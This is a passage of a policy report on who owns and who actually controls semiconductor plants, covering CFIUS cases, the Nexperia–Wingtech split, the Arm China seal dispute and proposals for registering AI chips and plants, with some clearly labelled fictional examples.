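The review may have been expensive for Magnachip's shareholders. Wise Road had offered $29 a share, but by the end of 2025, the year Magnachip closed its display chip business, the shares traded at around $3. The company might have declined under Wise Road too, but its shareholders would already have been paid.

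### AMD's two companies in Chengdu

In 2016, AMD formed a venture in China with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), an investment company linked to Sugon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The venture involved no purchase of an American company. AMD licensed its x86 processor technology to the venture for $293 million plus royalties, and the partners set up two companies in Chengdu.

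| Company | AMD | THATIC | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology | 51% | 49% | Held the licensed technology |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, known as Hygon | 30% | 70% | Designed and sold the processors |

AMD could therefore say that an AMD-majority company held its technology, while the Chinese partner could say that a Chinese-majority company made the product. Observers have usually attributed the split to AMD's cross-licence with Intel, which also holds x86 patents and lets AMD share them only with companies it controls. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the agreement's terms are only partly public.

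AMD's 51 percent holding did not give it full control. AMD did not consolidate either company in its accounts because it lacked the power to direct their main activities on its own. Under a test based on ownership alone, AMD would have counted as the parent of the company that held the technology.

In June 2019 a Wall Street Journal investigation reported that Defense Department officials had wanted CFIUS to review the venture, and that AMD had maintained the venture wasn't subject to review. Critics said AMD had given China the means to make its own advanced server processors, and that the venture's structure let it do so without a review.

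AMD strongly disputed this. It said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies starting in 2015, before it formed the venture, and that none objected. According to AMD, Commerce told it that the technology was not restricted. The company also said that the licensed designs performed less well than its own products and that it had protected its intellectual property.

AMD had at least a strong legal argument. A joint venture falls under CFIUS's rules only if a party contributes a US business to it and a foreign person could control that business. AMD contributed a licence and know-how. The regulations' current examples also support AMD's position, since software by itself isn't a business, although intellectual property together with land and equipment can be.

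AMD's defence answers the charge that it hid the venture, but not the policy objection. No agency had a rule for deciding whether China should have this capability. Commerce could check the technology against its list of controlled items, and CFIUS could examine acquisitions. A legal transfer of unrestricted technology to a new Chinese company didn't fit either test.

An early version of the 2018 law that modernised CFIUS would have covered contributions of intellectual property to foreign joint ventures. American technology companies objected, and legislators left such transfers to export controls instead. In June 2019 BIS put Sugon, THATIC and both Chengdu companies on the Entity List. AMD was the majority owner of one of them, and had already said it would license no newer technology to the venture. Hygon kept the technology it already had, went public in Shanghai in 2022 and still sells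 server processors that began with AMD's design.

A venture like this would now probably fall under American rules on outbound investment, which apply to American money going to China. Since January 2025, the Treasury has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese chips and AI and has prohibited others, including certain joint ventures. It received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That document, issued on 22 October 2026, proposes rules to carry out a law that Congress passed in December 2025, and is open for public comment until 7 December. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) explains that the changes would add prohibitions on biotechnology and more AI investments. Investors have to work out what the foreign company does and who is behind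 it, so these rules depend on the same ownership research as the export controls.

### Sales and resales outside CFIUS's reach

CFIUS can review a sale between two foreign firms only if it includes a US business. Huawei sold its x86 server business to investors from Henan in a deal between Chinese parties in China, so CFIUS had no part in it. If the Shenzhen group bought the fictional Ostrell Holdings, CFIUS could not review the purchase of its plants in Portugal and Mexico. If Ostrell had a sales subsidiary in Ohio, CFIUS could review that part of the purchase, but its ordinary powers still would not cover the factories.

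CFIUS clearance applies only to the transaction reviewed. A foreign owner with clearance can later sell an American factory to another foreign buyer. CFIUS could review the new sale, but unless filing was mandatory, it might have to find out through the press or a database. The approved owner can also be sold abroad. For example, the sale of a holding company in Singapore can give someone new control of a factory in Arizona without any document changing in Arizona.

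There is no public register of CFIUS conditions. By law the committee must keep what the parties tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Its annual report doesn't name the companies under the 234 agreements. Outsiders mostly learn of a case when a listed company tells its shareholders or the president issues an order. A supplier therefore can't look up whether a factory's owner has promised to keep its foreign parent away from certain technology.

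Confidentiality protects the ownership agreements and technical plans that companies hand over but would not show to competitors. Publishing only the existence of an agreement and the name of the plant would reveal much less. But it would still alert rivals and hostile governments to which factories the United States considers sensitive, so the case for publishing them isn't overwhelming.

### The cost of wider reviews and the use of conditions

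People who want CFIUS's powers to stay limited argue that every extension puts off investors, most of whom come from allies. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, according to the consultancy Rhodium Group. Some of that fall came from Beijing's own limits on money leaving the country, and many Americans would consider the rest a success. The critics are worried about investors from other countries. If a Delaware registration is enough to bring a Korean factory under review, foreign companies have a reason to incorporate elsewhere, and CFIUS would then lose the connection it relied on in the Magnachip case.

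CFIUS charges nothing for a declaration and $750 for a notice on a purchase the size of HieFo's. Legal advice and delay cost far more, and delay can end a sale by a company that is short of cash. Emcore was selling a business it had already decided to discontinue.

CFIUS can also address later sales without more jurisdiction, by writing conditions that bind the next owner of the business or that require government approval before the foreign owner increases its stake. Agreements from 2025 include terms on keeping certain facilities in the United States and on what happens if the company leaves a line of business. Conditions like these can still apply to a plant after it is sold, whereas an Entity List entry for a company doesn't transfer with the plant.

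The value of a CFIUS agreement or condition depends on someone checking compliance. The monitoring agencies made 40 site visits in 2025 for 234 agreements and conditions, so they reached at most about one in six. They also use audits, reports and outside monitors, and many of the agreements probably don't need a yearly visit. Still, most plants under conditions will probably go years between inspections.

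### Newport Wafer Fab

The British government had broader powers over the same kind of deal when it reviewed the sale of Newport Wafer Fab. The plant, in south Wales, was the country's largest chip factory and mainly made power chips for cars. Wingtech's Dutch subsidiary Nexperia, already a customer and 14 percent owner, bought the rest on 5 July 2021 for a reported £63 million.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act was not yet in force when Nexperia bought Newport Wafer Fab, but it allowed ministers to review deals completed since November 2020. The government announced a review on 25 May 2022, close to the end of the six months it had to call in deals it already knew about. On 16 November it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the company, which had by then been renamed Nexperia Newport. The official notice gave both names.

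The notice also gave the government's reasons, which concerned the site more than its current products. Newport might resume work on compound semiconductors, materials other than silicon that suit demanding uses such as radar and fast communications. Its location might also give Nexperia access to the expertise of nearby chip companies. Nexperia rejected the concerns and said the government had ignored the far-reaching remedies the company had offered.

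Nexperia challenged the order in court but also looked for a buyer. In November 2023 the American company Vishay agreed to pay $177 million, and it took over on 5 March 2024 after the British government approved the sale.

| Deal | Purchase | Government's decisive step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emcore's chip business | Closed 30 April 2024 | Order to sell, 2 January 2026 | Semtech bought HieFo, announced 3 March 2026 |
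| Magnachip | Agreed March 2021 | Order not to close, 15 June 2021 | Parties abandoned it, December 2021 |
| Newport Wafer Fab | Closed 5 July 2021 | Order to sell, 16 November 2022 | Vishay took over, 5 March 2024 |

Magnachip's case was by far the cleanest, because CFIUS stopped the sale before anyone took over the factories. But Nexperia ran the Newport plant for two years and eight months. Undoing a completed purchase takes time, and a government can't take back what the owner learned in the meantime.

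British law now makes some of these late interventions unnecessary. In 17 sensitive sectors, a buyer must get approval before it takes more than 25 percent of a company active in Britain, and a deal that closes without approval is void. The rules apply to British as well as foreign buyers, and they also cover assets and licences. In July 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. CFIUS would probably have had no power to review the same deal if an American university had made it.

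The British power, however, doesn't cover deals completed before 12 November 2020, and Wingtech had bought control of Nexperia by then. Nexperia also has a chip factory in Stockport, near Manchester. So ministers forced the sale of the Newport factory but left Stockport with the same owner, until the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia in 2025.

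## When the legal owner no longer runs the plant

A subsidiary of Wingtech still owns Nexperia after the Dutch intervention of autumn 2025, but a court in Amsterdam has taken away nearly all the votes attached to its shares. Nexperia owns all of a Chinese company with a packaging plant in Dongguan, but that company's managers have ignored Nexperia's instructions since October 2025. Ownership records would name both owners correctly but would not show who runs either company.

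### What it takes to give orders

Shareholders control a factory indirectly. They elect directors, the directors appoint a manager, and the manager hires staff, signs contracts and pays bills. Shareholders keep control only while each person in this chain accepts orders from the one above, and while banks, suppliers and officials agree on who can act for the company. In China, that agreement depends heavily on who holds the company seal and who is the legal representative.

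The seal, often called a chop, is a stamp that the company registers with the police. A stamped contract is good evidence that the company agreed to it, even if nobody signed. The legal representative, a single person named on the business licence, can bind the company by acting in its name. The company's own rules may limit that person's powers, but an outsider who made a deal in good faith can usually still enforce it.

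Suppose the fictional Ostrell Holdings opened a test plant in Suzhou and made a local manager its legal representative. She keeps the business licence and company seals in her safe, and the bank requires both the finance seal and her personal seal to release money. The board in Helsinki dismisses her, but she refuses to leave. Ostrell names a successor, but the local registry may ask for the licence and the company seal before it records the change. Ostrell can ask for a new seal, but officials will want to hear from the legal representative, and their records still list the dismissed manager. In the meantime, she continues to pay the staff and sign for deliveries.

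Chinese law now gives owners in this position somewhat more help. In 2019 the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider whether the person using a seal had authority, not only whether the stamp was genuine. Since July 2024 the new legal representative has been able to sign the application to register the change, so the old one can't block it by refusing to sign. But if the manager disputes the dismissal, the owner may still need a court ruling first.

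| Source of control | What it allows | What can go wrong for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Company seal | Stamping contracts, letters and official applications | Whoever has the stamp can use it until the company replaces it |
| Legal representative | Signing for the company and acting for it in court | The registry may be slow to accept a successor |
| Bank mandate | Paying wages and suppliers | Managers can open other accounts and send customers there |
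| Directors' votes | Appointing and dismissing managers | A dismissed manager may not go |
| Court-appointed administrator | Voting shares that belong to someone else | Courts in other countries may ignore the appointment |
| Workforce | Running the machines | Staff may follow whoever pays them |

A share register doesn't show whether the legal owner still runs the plant. But China's public company register names the legal representative, so an exporter can check whether the owner recognises that person.

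### Arm China's seal

Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to chip makers. In June 2018 it sold 51 percent of its Chinese business for $775 million to a group of mostly Chinese investors led by the private equity firm Hopu. Allen Wu, who ran the business, became chairman, chief executive and legal representative of the new venture, Arm China. He also controlled about a sixth of its shares through his own companies.

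In June 2020 Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss Wu. Arm and Hopu, the company's two main shareholders, said he had undisclosed conflicts of interest, chiefly over Alphatecture, an investment fund he had set up. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed. He still had the company seal and was still the registered legal representative, so Arm China announced on its own social media account that he remained in charge, while Arm and Hopu said he was not. Companies linked to Wu went to court in Shenzhen over the dismissal.

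Arm could not easily abandon Arm China, its route to Chinese customers, who brought in around a fifth of Arm's revenue. The deadlock lasted almost 23 months, until late April 2022, when the Shenzhen registry accepted Liu Renchen as legal representative and the board made Liu and Eric Chen joint chief executives.

Wu had not agreed to this and went on contesting his removal, although some accounts call it a settlement. The investors who wanted him out had held most of the shares and nearly all the board votes throughout, but this helped them little until a local office accepted their candidate and changed the official record.

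Arm didn't gain control of Arm China afterwards either. Shortly before the registry acted, Arm had moved its stake to a company controlled by its parent, SoftBank, and kept an indirect interest of just under 5 percent. Arm's prospectus for its 2023 stock market listing warned investors that neither Arm nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations.

Arm China has no factory. The dispute was over engineers and licence contracts, which are easier to hold on to than a plant that needs materials every day.

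### How Nexperia came to belong to Wingtech

Nexperia began as part of the Dutch electronics group Philips, which separated its chip business as NXP in 2006. In February 2017, NXP sold its standard products division for about $2.75 billion to JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital, the two Chinese investment firms that BIS later put on the Entity List alongside Wingtech. The division became Nexperia. Wingtech then bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than RMB 30 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general law for screening such purchases until 2023.

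Nexperia makes more than 110 billion transistors, diodes and other simple parts a year for cars, phones and household appliances, but it does not make AI processors. Its wafers come mostly from its own fabs in Germany and Britain, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them. The plant in Dongguan, China, accounted for about 70 percent of the company's output, according to TrendForce (2025). The European and Chinese operations therefore could not serve customers for long without each other.

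### The minister's order and the court's measures

Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, summarises the Dutch judges' concerns about his conduct. Nexperia had placed very large wafer orders with WSS, a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. It had also promised the Dutch state that it would change its governance because of the coming American ownership rule, but had not done so.

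On 30 September 2025, a day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff without permission. He wrote to the lower house of parliament that Zhang had been moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own, and that there were plans to close or sharply reduce the European sites once enough had moved (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

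The Dutch order left Nexperia's daily production alone but gave the state a veto over moving assets and dismissing executives. Karremans said the Netherlands had not taken control of the company, because the state could only review and stop harmful decisions. That describes the order fairly, but the veto gives the state considerable power, and CFIUS would probably treat it as control if a foreign investor held it.

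On 1 October, some of Nexperia's directors brought a case to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended Zhang immediately and confirmed the suspension on 7 October after a hearing. It also appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, Yuching Holding, the subsidiary through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, still owns its shares but no longer has a majority at shareholders' meetings while the case lasts. The court left it in control of one share so that it could attend those meetings and receive shareholder information.

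### China's export block

On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch government made its order public, the Chinese commerce ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts and sub-assemblies, as Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) of 14 October reports. Most of Nexperia's chips passed through Dongguan, so shortages spread quickly and some customers had to stop production.

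The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed that the exports would resume. China then exempted chips for civilian use but, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*, did not say what counted as civilian. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

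Wingtech got nothing back. The court's measures did not depend on the minister's order, so Zhang stayed suspended and the administrator kept the votes.

### Two businesses with one name

The Enterprise Chamber could remove Zhang from the Dutch companies but could not make anyone in Dongguan obey his replacements. On 18 October Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to follow only its domestic management, according to Caixin's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). NTD's *Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Arm Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch HQ* reports that staff could refuse outside instructions, even those sent by company email, unless a legal representative in China approved them.

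The Chinese unit argued that its companies were independent under Chinese corporate law. They are separate legal persons, but their shareholder was Nexperia B.V. in Nijmegen, and shareholders normally choose a company's directors. The Dutch head office called the claim of independence false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Nexperia Says Ousted CEO Spreading ‘Falsehoods’* (2025). The head office had the better legal argument, but that did not change who ran the plant.

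In its *Update on company developments* (5 November 2025), Nexperia's head office accused the Chinese companies of misappropriating their corporate seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts, directing customers to pay into those accounts, and sending false information to customers, suppliers and employees. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the local managers had taken over nearly every means of control available inside a Chinese company.

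Nijmegen's remaining control over the plant came from supplying its wafers. It stopped supplying Dongguan directly on 26 October, saying that the plant had refused to pay. Cheng (2025) reported in *Nexperia's China unit pledges stable chip supply despite Dutch headwinds* that the Chinese unit replied that it had enough stock and had found new wafer suppliers, and promised stable deliveries "through the end of the year and beyond". Nexperia then warned that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of anything the plant had delivered since 13 October, even though it owned the plant and the chips could carry its name.

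Several carmakers kept the old supply chain going themselves by buying wafers from Nexperia in Europe and shipping them to the Chinese unit for packaging, according to reports cited in Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

The split also affected the Dutch side of the company. Nexperia suspended a human resources employee who, according to Taylor Wessing, was possibly acting as a front man for Zhang. The employee sued to return to work and lost.

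Both sides have since been replacing what the other used to supply. In March 2026 the Chinese unit announced small batches of simple devices made on 12-inch wafers, which Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* describes as part of an independent supply chain. These batches are far too small to replace the European fabs' output, but the unit can also buy wafers elsewhere. The Nijmegen headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers.

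By the end of August 2026, Nexperia's head office was saying that the Chinese companies had been outside its governance since October 2025, that it had "no control" over them and that they played no part in its current operations (Nexperia, 2026). The same statement ends with a company description that still uses the figures from before the split, more than 12,500 employees and 110 billion products a year. If those figures still include Dongguan, anyone who uses them to estimate capacity will credit the head office in Nijmegen with a plant it doesn't control.

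| Company | Owner on paper | Who runs it, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuching Holding | Wingtech | Wingtech |
| Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V., Nijmegen | Yuching, with all but one share under administration | Interim managers and court-appointed officials |
| Nexperia Semiconductor (China) | Nexperia B.V., 100% | Local managers; the Dutch officials say Wingtech controls them |

### The investigation and the lawsuits

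On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept its measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues, and had restricted the powers of European managers. The chamber found good reasons for doubt, but whether there was mismanagement can be decided only after the investigators report.

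Wingtech had already appealed the first measures to the Dutch Supreme Court. In May 2026 it also sued Nexperia and several of its managers in China, in the Dongguan Intermediate People's Court.

| Claim | Against | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|
| Wingtech and Yuching, in Dongguan | Nexperia's Dutch companies, its equipment unit ITEC and three individuals | RMB 8 billion and the return of control |
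| Nexperia, in Amsterdam | Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies | $2 billion |
| Zhang's side | The Dutch state | €8 billion, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reports |

The two claims for eight billion are easy to confuse, but the claim against the Dutch state is in euros and is worth several times as much as the one in Dongguan.

In late August the Dongguan court froze about RMB 2.14 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the freeze covers Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, including all of Nexperia Semiconductor (China). Nexperia replied that Chinese courts often grant such orders easily, without ruling on the merits, and that its operations were unaffected. The last claim is believable because Nexperia had already lost operational control of those companies, but the freeze should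 stop it from selling them.

Nexperia's own lawsuit followed in early November. It alleges that the defendants broke internal agreements and built a rival supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Two of the defendants are Chinese companies that a share register shows as part of Nexperia's own group. Wingtech rejected the allegations and said it had not yet been formally served with a summons. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a Dutch court granted Nexperia an injunction around the same time to protect its intellectual property in the EU.

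The most recent ruling in the main case came on 11 November. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes it using statements from both sides. The Enterprise Chamber found that Wingtech was undermining the court's earlier decisions and called this an "abuse of law". It gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, one of which asks for all of Nexperia B.V.'s shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continues. The court also barred Wingtech from using a Dongguan ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets, and from obstructing Nexperia's work with partners such as Tata Electronics of India. Most of the orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

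Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. According to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech also warned that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law. So a company that buys into Nexperia, or only licenses its technology, could violate the Dongguan court's orders by doing something the Amsterdam court protects.

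The Dongguan court can freeze Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries. If Wingtech runs up fines, the Dutch court can reach Wingtech's most obvious asset in the Netherlands, which is Nexperia.

### Wingtech's case and the Dutch case

Wingtech says the Dutch authorities took a healthy company from its lawful owner because the owner was Chinese. It points out that the court first acted in a single day, without hearing from Wingtech, and that the Dutch state took part in the proceedings, according to Just Auto. It says it has respected the limits of a shareholder's role and done nothing to disrupt Nexperia's business. The suspended chief executive denies the allegations against him.

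There is evidence for part of this. *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that, according to court papers, American officials warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed. The minister's order came a day after the American rule and a day before the directors went to court. The rift that cut off supplies began after the court's measures, as the court acknowledged in February.

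In the Dutch account, Zhang was using Nexperia to help another of his companies, and Nexperia's own directors asked the court to stop him. The government denies acting under American pressure or taking part in the decision to suspend him. The court says the minister's order played no role in its February ruling. It heard Wingtech before confirming the measures, and again in January 2026 before keeping them. The wafer orders to WSS would raise questions about a chief executive of any nationality who had a stake in the supplier.

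These accounts are at least partly compatible. American pressure may well have decided when the Dutch state acted, and Zhang may also have had a serious conflict of interest. The harder dispute is about how long the measures should last. The court-appointed officials now argue that returning control to Wingtech would threaten Nexperia's ability to operate, because of export controls in several countries. They are probably right, but their argument has little to do with wafer orders. It means that an owner can be kept out because a foreign government has listed it, which is close to what Wingtech has complained about all along.

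One solution would be to change ownership to match control. Wingtech says the officials proposed a structure called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say Wingtech has misrepresented confidential talks and that they are not seeking to divide the company. But they are sounding out investors about a majority or minority stake.

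Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent to RMB 2.1 billion, and it lost RMB 623 million. Yicai Global blames the dispute over control, though the sale of the assembly plants to Luxshare must explain a good part of the fall. Company accounts generally include a subsidiary's sales only if the parent controls it, so a drop like this can alert outsiders to a loss of control that a share register doesn't show.

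### What carries over to AI hardware

If the American Affiliates Rule returns in January 2027, its ownership test will, on a plain reading, cover both the Nijmegen and Dongguan companies, because Wingtech will wholly own both through a chain of subsidiaries. Yet Wingtech can't give orders in Nijmegen, but it can in Dongguan if the Dutch officials are right. The Dutch government was seeking an exemption for Nexperia in November 2025, when the administrator already had the votes, so it evidently didn't expect court administration alone to satisfy the Americans.

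The means of taking control don't depend on the product. A Chinese subsidiary that makes memory for data centres has a seal, a legal representative and a payroll, just like one that packages transistors. At SK hynix's plant in Dalian, for example, BIS can block new machines, but the machines already there would stay if the local managers stopped following the owner's instructions.

There is no sign that this is about to happen in Dalian, and the two disputes indicate why it is uncommon. Nexperia's local managers had the support of the group's Chinese owner, and a Chinese court has since granted that owner's requests. Wu lacked the support of the main Chinese investor and, in the end, of the Shenzhen registry, and he lost. A foreign owner is safer if it has no dispute with a Chinese shareholder and local officials do not intervene.

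Nexperia's experience is a poor guide to how long a breakaway AI plant could keep working. Many companies make wafers for simple transistors, so the Dongguan plant could look for new suppliers within weeks. A plant that packages AI processors needs chips and memory that only a handful of companies make, so it might soon run out of them. A server factory would similarly depend on its processor supplier. A memory fab makes its own chips from wafers, so it could probably run for longer, until it needed spare parts and service from foreign toolmakers.

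## Registering plants and chips instead of companies

When Nexperia split in October 2025, its packaging plant in Dongguan kept the same address, machines and workers, but the company records no longer showed who ran it. Governments could deal with this by keeping a register of plants, with a fixed entry for each site that is updated when the companies behind it change. Most published proposals would register chips instead, because their main purpose is to track where AI computing power ends up.

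### Early proposals for tracking chips

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of the owners of advanced AI chips to help check that nobody breaks agreed limits on training very large AI models. Chip makers would report the first buyer of each chip, owners would report resales, and inspectors would confirm that owners still had their chips.

Inspectors would not have to count every chip. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 5 percent of its registered chips. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 95 percent chance of being in place, so the chance that a sample of 59 reveals nothing is

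0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

A sample of 59 chips would therefore expose the owner about 19 times out of 20, whether the owner holds ten thousand chips or a million. But the inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves, and the owner must not have time to bring chips back.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggested a similar international registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Chipmakers and resellers would report each transfer, and every chip would have a unique identifier.

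In October 2023, an American executive order told companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power to the government. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, so few if any companies would have met it at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Treaty drafts that include the factories

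Researchers who want a treaty limiting AI development have looked further up the supply chain, because it is easier to count chips at a few factories than after they have spread around the world. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketched a hypothetical system for doing this, without recommending it as policy. Cutting-edge fabs would account for their AI chips and chipmaking machines, and inspectors would look for undeclared machines and monitor the exits.

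*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closest to a register of plants. It proposes a Global Compute Supply Registry, where makers of advanced AI chips would register their facilities and report production volumes, technical specifications and destinations to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with fab logs, customs documents and large buyers' records. The reports would not cover who owns the plants.

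*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed rules. Each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would register the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would need approval from the treaty's technical body, and the country would have to give 14 days' notice.

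The draft doesn't require the owner's name. That makes sense in a treaty, because the government is responsible for everything on its territory, but it would not help an exporter who needs to know whether a customer has a Chinese parent. The draft also provides for monitoring chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also proposes this, tracking each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation and halting production at any fab that inspectors could not track.

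No government has adopted these drafts, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

### The Chip Security Act

A much narrower proposal, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming American law. Members of the House introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*) on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

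Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with a bill on chip sales to China and one on chipmaking machines. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. The final text was not yet out on 4 December. Congress passes the defence bill every year, so the act will probably become law, although NVIDIA successfully lobbied to remove a similar chip measure from last year's bill.

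The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June, shows how the act might work. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be an audit of the buyer's premises, a signal from the chip, or a periodic statement from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. The company could use such statements only if it keeps control of the chips, so a firm like Aivres that sells its servers could not use this method.

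The signal method estimates a chip's location by timing its response to a server. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip in southern Malaysia should respond to a server in Singapore almost at once. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The timing shows roughly where the chip is, but not who is using it.

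The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but a later announcement supports Foster's account. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips (neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026).

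The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more staff and $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. It also puts the costs the bill would impose on companies below $214 million a year. That figure leaves out the cost of conditions attached to export licences, which the office doesn't count as new mandates, so it probably excludes most of what companies would spend on audits and tracking.

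The act would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current end-user. Commerce could demand the information from anyone involved in making or selling the chip. But the record is optional. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises this, the long deadlines and the lack of surprise inspections. Rehman has no legal training, but is right that the text uses the word "may". Another duty seems to have weakened since March. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, while the June text only lets Commerce do so.

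The June text exempts chips in the United States, and its security mechanisms do not apply to companies that only fabricate chips. Plants would therefore appear, at most, as places where a chip had been.

| Proposal | What each entry describes | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | A chip | Its owner and each resale |
| Sastry and colleagues' registry | A chip | Each transfer |
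| Executive order of 2023, revoked | A company with a large cluster | Location and computing power |
| Global Compute Supply Registry | A chip maker and its plants | Output, specifications and destinations |
| Scher and colleagues' register | A cluster of chips | Location, type, quantity and serial numbers |
| Chip Security Act | An exported chip | Location and current end-user, if Commerce chooses |

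### What a plant record would contain

None of these proposals includes a full record of a plant and the companies behind it. The next table shows what such a record might contain for the Braga chip-testing plant that the fictional Ostrell Packaging sold to Minho Test.

| Field | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Site number | PT-0117 | PT-0117 |
| Location | Map coordinates and address in Braga | Same |
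| Equipment and output | Chip testing, 1 to 3 million chips a month | Same |
| Operator | Ostrell Packaging | Minho Test |
| Legal holder | Ostrell Packaging, with its registration number | Minho Test, with its registration number |
| Owners | Ostrell Holdings, 100%, until 30 June | The former plant manager, 100%, from 1 July |

The site number is a persistent identifier for a plant, like those used for companies. An address alone is a poor substitute because one place can appear under several street names, as Inspur's seems to. If an owner divided the site, each part would need a new number linked to the old one.

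The equipment field records what the plant can do, which determines whether it belongs in the register. A fab might report its most advanced process and how many wafers it can start each month, a packaging plant might report the types of package it makes, and a server factory might report how many racks it can build. Competitors would find exact figures valuable, so companies would object that the register exposes trade secrets. Regulators could reduce that risk by recording output in broad bands, as in the table, and keeping this field confidential while publishing the others.

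Machines can also leave a site. If Minho Test sold its testers to a factory in another country, the Braga number would refer to a nearly empty building. So the register would also need serial numbers for the most important equipment, much like the accounts of chipmaking machines in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

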